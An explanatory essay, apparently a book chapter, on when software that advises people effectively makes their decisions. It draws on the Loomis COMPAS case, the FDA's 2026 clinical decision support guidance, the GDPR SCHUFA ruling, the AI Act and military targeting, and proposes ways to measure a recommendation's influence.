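A caseworker overrides the software only when she has first-hand news about a family. She does so on 40 of the office's 1,000 test files, and she signs all 1,000 decisions. But on 150 of the 960 files where she follows the software, she would have decided differently on her own, so it is unclear whether she or the software made those decisions.

Many laws are stricter about software that decides than about software that advises. Courts and regulators have distinguished the two in different ways. Some ask who formally makes the decision, some whether that person could review the basis for the software's output, and some how far the output determines the result in practice.

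### A secret score that a judge may consider

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached, which rated Loomis as high risk on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation. Loomis received six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

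Eric Loomis argued on appeal that he couldn't check the accuracy of his COMPAS score because its formula was a trade secret, that the score described a group and not him, and that it took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It noted that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his COMPAS report, such as his number of arrests, even though he couldn't see how the formula weighted them.

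The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating it as "the determinative factor" in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.

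The line between decision support and decision-making depends mainly on who decides. A judge weighed the factors and gave reasons, so the COMPAS score counted as support. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it.

That distinction is hard to apply. Suppose a judge roughly adds up points for the crime, the defendant's record and the risk score, and rules out probation at ten or more. If the crime and the record come to twelve, the score makes no difference. If they come to nine, the defendant goes to prison if the score is high. The score is useful to the judge only if it sometimes changes the ruling, and in those cases it is decisive, even if it contributes only one point in ten.

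Even if a court must give independent reasons for a sentence, a score can still affect its length. Loomis faced a maximum of 17 years and six months, and the same facts could have supported many shorter sentences. A score could add two years to a sentence without changing any of the other reasons for it.

The court's main evidence that the score hadn't mattered was the sentencing judge's statement, at a later hearing, that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. This may be true, but people are bad at identifying what influenced them, as the experiments with swapped photographs showed. The judge had also said that the score reinforced the other factors, and reinforcement can make someone surer of a decision without their noticing.

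Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, also noted that the court had repeatedly asked both sides at the hearing how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet had refused to let the company that made it submit a brief. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it. That would give an appeal court more to examine, but a judge could write carefully about the score's weaknesses and still be swayed by it.

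### Software a doctor can check

US law on medical software asks what the person could have reviewed. Since 2016, software that supports clinical decisions has been exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, explains how it reads them in non-binding guidance issued on 29 January 2026, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). In brief, exempt software:

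1. does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings;
2. works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines;
3. supports or gives recommendations to a health professional;
4. lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Under the fourth criterion, the FDA doesn't have to check the software if the doctor can check the recommendation, because the doctor's review substitutes for the agency's.

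Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a doctor is unlikely to have time for the review. The FDA also says that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. Software that predicts a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be exempt from the device rules, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis also counts as a device. But the 24 hours are not a fixed limit. An official explained at the FDA's public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) that some predictions of harm within a day might still leave enough time for review.

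In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley calls this part of the guidance controversial, because doctors make urgent decisions all the time and the FDA supports its concern with a single article from 2004. The criticism of the citation is fair. Newer experiments that tested doctors with planted errors support the general worry about over-reliance, but they are weaker evidence that urgency makes it worse. The rule can also be justified without any claim about bias, since nobody can review something they have no time to read.

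For software that isn't urgent, the FDA recommends that the maker disclose, in plain language:

- what the software is for, and which professionals and patients it is meant for;
- what information it needs, and of what quality;
- how the maker developed and validated it, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant facts about the particular patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

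The recommendations apply however complex the software is, and even if its workings are a trade secret. A neural network could therefore qualify if its maker described the method and the studies well enough. Officials at the briefing said large language models may qualify too.

A description of validation data probably doesn't let a doctor review the basis of one output. Suppose software recommends an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. According to its documentation, the recommendations were right for 92% of 4,000 patients in six hospitals. The doctor knows that this patient has just returned from a country where resistance to that antibiotic is common. She sees that travel isn't on the list of inputs, so she knows to take it into account herself. The 92% figure doesn't help her do this, because it would be the same whether or not the patient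 had travelled.

The list would help the doctor much less if the software used 300 items from the medical record. She might find the patient's kidney disease among them without learning whether it had affected the recommendation. The FDA seems to recognise this, because it adds that knowing how the software applied its logic to the patient will help a doctor understand the basis for the recommendation. This is fairly easy in the FDA's three worked examples of the fourth criterion, because the doctor can look up the source and compare it with her patient. One example matches kidney patients to treatment guidelines, another ranks cancer drugs using published studies, and the last compares a lung patient's daily walking distance with that of similar patients.

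London and Durán would probably reply that a good record is the best basis there is. They may be right about when a doctor should follow the software. But a doctor who follows a recommendation because the software is usually right is relying primarily on the software, and software intended for that use isn't exempt. If validation data alone were enough, to "independently review" a recommendation would mean little more than reading that someone had tested the software. An opaque model with an excellent record might deserve a doctor's reliance and still belong under FDA regulation as a device.

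The officials at the briefing said the FDA also had no specific recommendations for tests with users that would show the review works. A maker can therefore give doctors everything on the list without finding out whether those doctors catch a wrong recommendation from the software.

The 2026 guidance is less strict about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails the third criterion, because support means offering options. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. This covers software that names one antibiotic or gives one risk score. According to Cooley, software had to offer more than one recommendation to avoid enforcement under the 2022 guidance.

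The change is sensible in simple cases, since padding a list with bad options wastes a doctor's time. But someone has to judge that no other option is appropriate, and this may be the judgment the doctor was supposed to make. If software recommends only a surgeon for a patient with chronic back pain, the doctor sees neither physiotherapy nor the reason it was excluded. The hiker in the fog had the same problem with a tool that recommended only the left path.

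### When a score is itself the decision

European data-protection law offers a way to judge whether a person made a decision or only signed it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Safeguards apply in all three cases, and for contracts and consent they include the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision.

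A company could seemingly avoid all this by supplying a score and leaving the decision to someone else. The German credit agency SCHUFA gave a woman known as OQ a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it described its methods only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said its clients made the actual decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) did not accept that this settled the matter. Its 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling, held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A score with that much influence affects a person significantly, even if the lender issues the refusal.

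The CJEU also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. OQ would then have no way to get the explanation she was entitled to. The later ruling on CK's phone contract, which set out what an explanation must contain, would have been much less useful without this one.

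The ruling does not define "strongly". A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the conclusion depends on a factual finding about how lenders use the score. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank and as minor evidence at another. The finding also concerned only low scores. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score but still look closely at people with high ones, so that the score decides refusals but not approvals.

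Regulators applied the ruling in 2025. An Austrian man ordered electricity online from the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which welcomed him as a customer and cancelled the contract a minute later because of his credit rating. The privacy group behind his complaint argued that nobody could have considered the application in that time, according to heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent*. The Austrian data-protection authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement, according to the German privacy site datenschutz-notizen. The authority banned the credit agency, KSV1870, from calculating scores on him for automated decisions without his consent. It accepted the supplier's own automated screening as necessary for the contract, but reprimanded the company for not being open about it.

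Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000 for answering people's questions about automated credit card refusals with stock phrases. Some of the rejected applicants had good credit scores, according to Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2892*. The company accepted the fine, according to the authority's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025).

Neither company had a person in the process, so these cases don't show what would have happened if an employee had glanced at each refusal and clicked "confirm". The credit agency CRIF notified its clients that their duties to the people they assess depend on whether they "significantly" use its score or also apply other criteria, including manual intervention. A lender could respond by giving staff real discretion, or by only having them confirm the result. The wording of the SCHUFA ruling supports looking at how much the score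 influences decisions in practice, because a lender can draw strongly on a score even when an employee is involved.

The tests can give different answers about the same system:

| | Does a person formally decide? | Can that person review the basis? | Does the output usually settle the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS score at Loomis's sentencing | Yes | Only the answers that went into it | Unknown |
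| Low SCHUFA score | Yes, according to SCHUFA | No | Yes |
| Kidney treatments matched to guidelines | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Filter that discards reports | No | No | Yes |

The influence test seems the best of these for deciding when people need protection, because the score's effect on OQ didn't depend on who signed the refusal. It is also the hardest to apply from documents alone, because a court has to investigate how a bank behaves rather than just read a signature or a manual.

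### Proposals to change Article 22

The European Commission wants to loosen Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its proposal would change when an automated decision counts as "necessary" for a contract. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, argues that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, automation could become lawful simply because the business model depends on it. For example, an electricity supplier that advertised sign-up in 60 seconds could say it had no time for a person to look. Domínguez de Olazábal works for EDRi, a digital-rights group that campaigns against much of the package, but the Austrian decision suggests the worry is realistic, because the authority accepted an automated check as necessary under the existing, stricter wording.

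The member states' first draft of a common position, from early 2026, deleted the Commission's proposal to allow more fully automated decisions, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, covers pseudonymised data, research and several other parts of the GDPR but mentions no change to Article 22. It may have left such a change out, so this is only weak evidence about the agreed text. Talks with the European Parliament were to start once its members had settled their own position, according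 to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two sides adopt an agreed text, Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply.

### Influence and oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act combines an influence test with a review test. It lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Article 6(3) then exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it doesn't "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must do at least one of these:

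- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories;
- an improvement to work that a person has already finished;
- a check for departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's finished assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
- preparation for an assessment that a person will make.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption from high-risk status, so a score predicting whether someone will repay a loan stays high-risk however carefully a bank employee reviews it. A provider therefore cannot avoid that status by arguing, as SCHUFA did to OQ, that the lender makes the actual decision.

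The weak point is that a company that thinks its system qualifies makes the assessment itself, documenting it before selling the system. The company knows what it designed the software to do, but it may not know how tired staff will use it. For example, a program that only sorts job applications into "complete" and "incomplete" looks like it performs a narrow procedural task, but if recruiters never open the "incomplete" folder, the program has rejected everyone in it.

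Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. These powers are useful, and including automation bias is more realistic than only requiring a human decision. But Article 14 mostly covers what overseers must be able to do. A bank could give its staff a clear manual and an override button without measuring whether they used the button when they should.

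These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses. The Council gave the amendments final approval on 29 June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 29 June 2026). In the meantime, Article 22 of the GDPR partly overlaps with these duties, but only for decisions that count as solely automated.

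### A thousand targets in a day

The AI Act doesn't cover military systems. For these, the line between decision support and decision-making depends mostly on the formal test of whether a human makes the final decision. In its 2026 campaign against Iran, the US military used the Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help find and rank targets. The campaign hit about 1,000 targets on its first day. The official position is that humans always make the final decision.

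Even if that position is true, it may reveal little about how much anyone decided. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If five teams had shared the work equally and started that morning, each would have had about seven minutes per target. Fifty teams would have had 72 minutes. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets weeks earlier and examined them at length. The pace is therefore a reason to ask how long people spent on each target and what they looked at, but it isn't enough to establish either.

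The same caution applies to the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. US forces used Maven during the campaign, but it hasn't been established that AI selected the school or affected the decision to strike. A system can help plan a campaign without proposing every target in it.

To settle the question, investigators would need to know who or what first put the building on a list, which records described it, how old those records were, and what the people approving the strike saw. If an old record still showed the building as part of a military site, an analyst could have copied the mistake without any AI, or software could have ranked the building highly because of it. A human would have made the decision in either case, but a reviewer who saw only the software's summary might have had no chance to notice the mistake, while one who opened a recent photograph might have seen a playground.

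### Measuring who decides

An institution can collect better evidence than a signature. The easiest to get is the override rate, the share of outputs that people depart from. In Loomis's case, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin cited guidance from the state's corrections department that staff could be expected to disagree with a risk assessment in about 10% of cases, but the court had no figure for how often staff or judges actually disagreed.

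A low override rate is ambiguous, because people may follow an output that they would have chosen anyway. If the caseworker never abandons an answer that she and the software share, then

share of decisions the software changed = share on which she would have disagreed alone − share she overrides

Three offices with the same override rate can be in very different positions:

| | Would have disagreed alone | Overrides | Decisions the software changed |
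|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Office B | 19% | 4% | 15% |
| Office C | 40% | 4% | 36% |

In office A, the caseworkers think for themselves and happen to agree with good software, or with bad software that makes the same mistakes they do. Office B resembles the caseworker who changed their answer in 80% of disagreements. In office C, the software decides more than a third of the files. An inspector who saw only the 4% couldn't tell these offices apart.

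Accuracy figures can help estimate how often software changes a caseworker's decisions. If the software is right 99% of the time and a caseworker working alone is right 90% of the time, they must disagree on between 9% and 11% of files. If she overrides it on 1% of files, it is changing between 8% and 10% of her decisions. It would then be misleading to tell a family that the software only advises her, even though the changes may be excellent, since the software is usually right when they disagree.

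A high override rate doesn't prove that staff are judging cases independently either. If managers set staff a target of overriding 10% of recommendations, a busy caseworker could meet it by picking files at random.

The most direct way to measure how much a recommendation influences decisions is to change it and see whether the decisions change too. The office could take 200 closed files that its current staff haven't seen, and randomly show "close" to half the caseworkers and "visit" to the other half. If they close 85% of the files marked "close" and 25% of the same files marked "visit", the recommendation changes the closure rate by 60 percentage points. A difference of zero would mean that the recommendation has no effect, and a difference of 100 would mean that it determines every decision. The test puts no family at risk, because the real cases are already closed.

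The same method would show how strongly a lender draws on a credit score, which the finding in the SCHUFA case can't. Suppose two lenders each refuse 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. They then give the same applications to other employees, with acceptable scores in place of the low ones. At one lender the refusals fall to 10, so about 85 of the original refusals depended on the score. At the other they fall only to 90, because most of these applicants also have no income. Both lenders refuse low scorers "in almost all cases", but only the first draws strongly on the score.

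Researchers could have given Loomis's file to several dozen judges, showing some a high COMPAS score and others a low one. The result would describe judges in general and couldn't prove what his own judge would have done, but it would be better evidence than one judge's recollection. Staff may be more careful when they know they are in a test, so the office could check the result on live files by randomly withholding the recommendation, as the researchers in Dane County did with judges deciding bail.

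A large effect isn't necessarily a fault. An ideal user of the office's software would follow it on every school report, so its output would rightly decide those files. Whether people should follow a system is a separate question from whether it is making the decision, but as a system improves, the answer to both will more often be yes. An office in that position should say openly that the software decides, and give families the protections that go with an automated decision, including an explanation and a real chance to have a person review it.

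Review times can show that a caseworker isn't reviewing the files. If the nurse's report takes four minutes to read and the caseworker confirms most closures within 40 seconds, she isn't reading the report. Long review times are weaker evidence, because she may have left the file open while she answered the phone. The office should compare times within the same kind of file. A caseworker who spends six minutes on recommendations to visit and one minute on recommendations to close is giving the least attention to the recommendations whose mistakes are hardest to discover later.

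These figures mean little if she isn't free to reject the recommendation. The office can measure how much longer an override takes than an acceptance, how often supervisors reverse overrides, and whether staff who frequently override get worse appraisals. It can also check whether she can choose something the screen doesn't offer, such as ringing the nurse. In a military headquarters, the equivalent would be checking whether an officer's refusal takes a target off the list or only sends it to another officer for approval.

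Override rates are no use for judging filters, because caseworkers never see the reports that filters discard. The office has to check a random sample of those reports, as the recruiter did with rejected job applications, and count how many a caseworker would have acted on.
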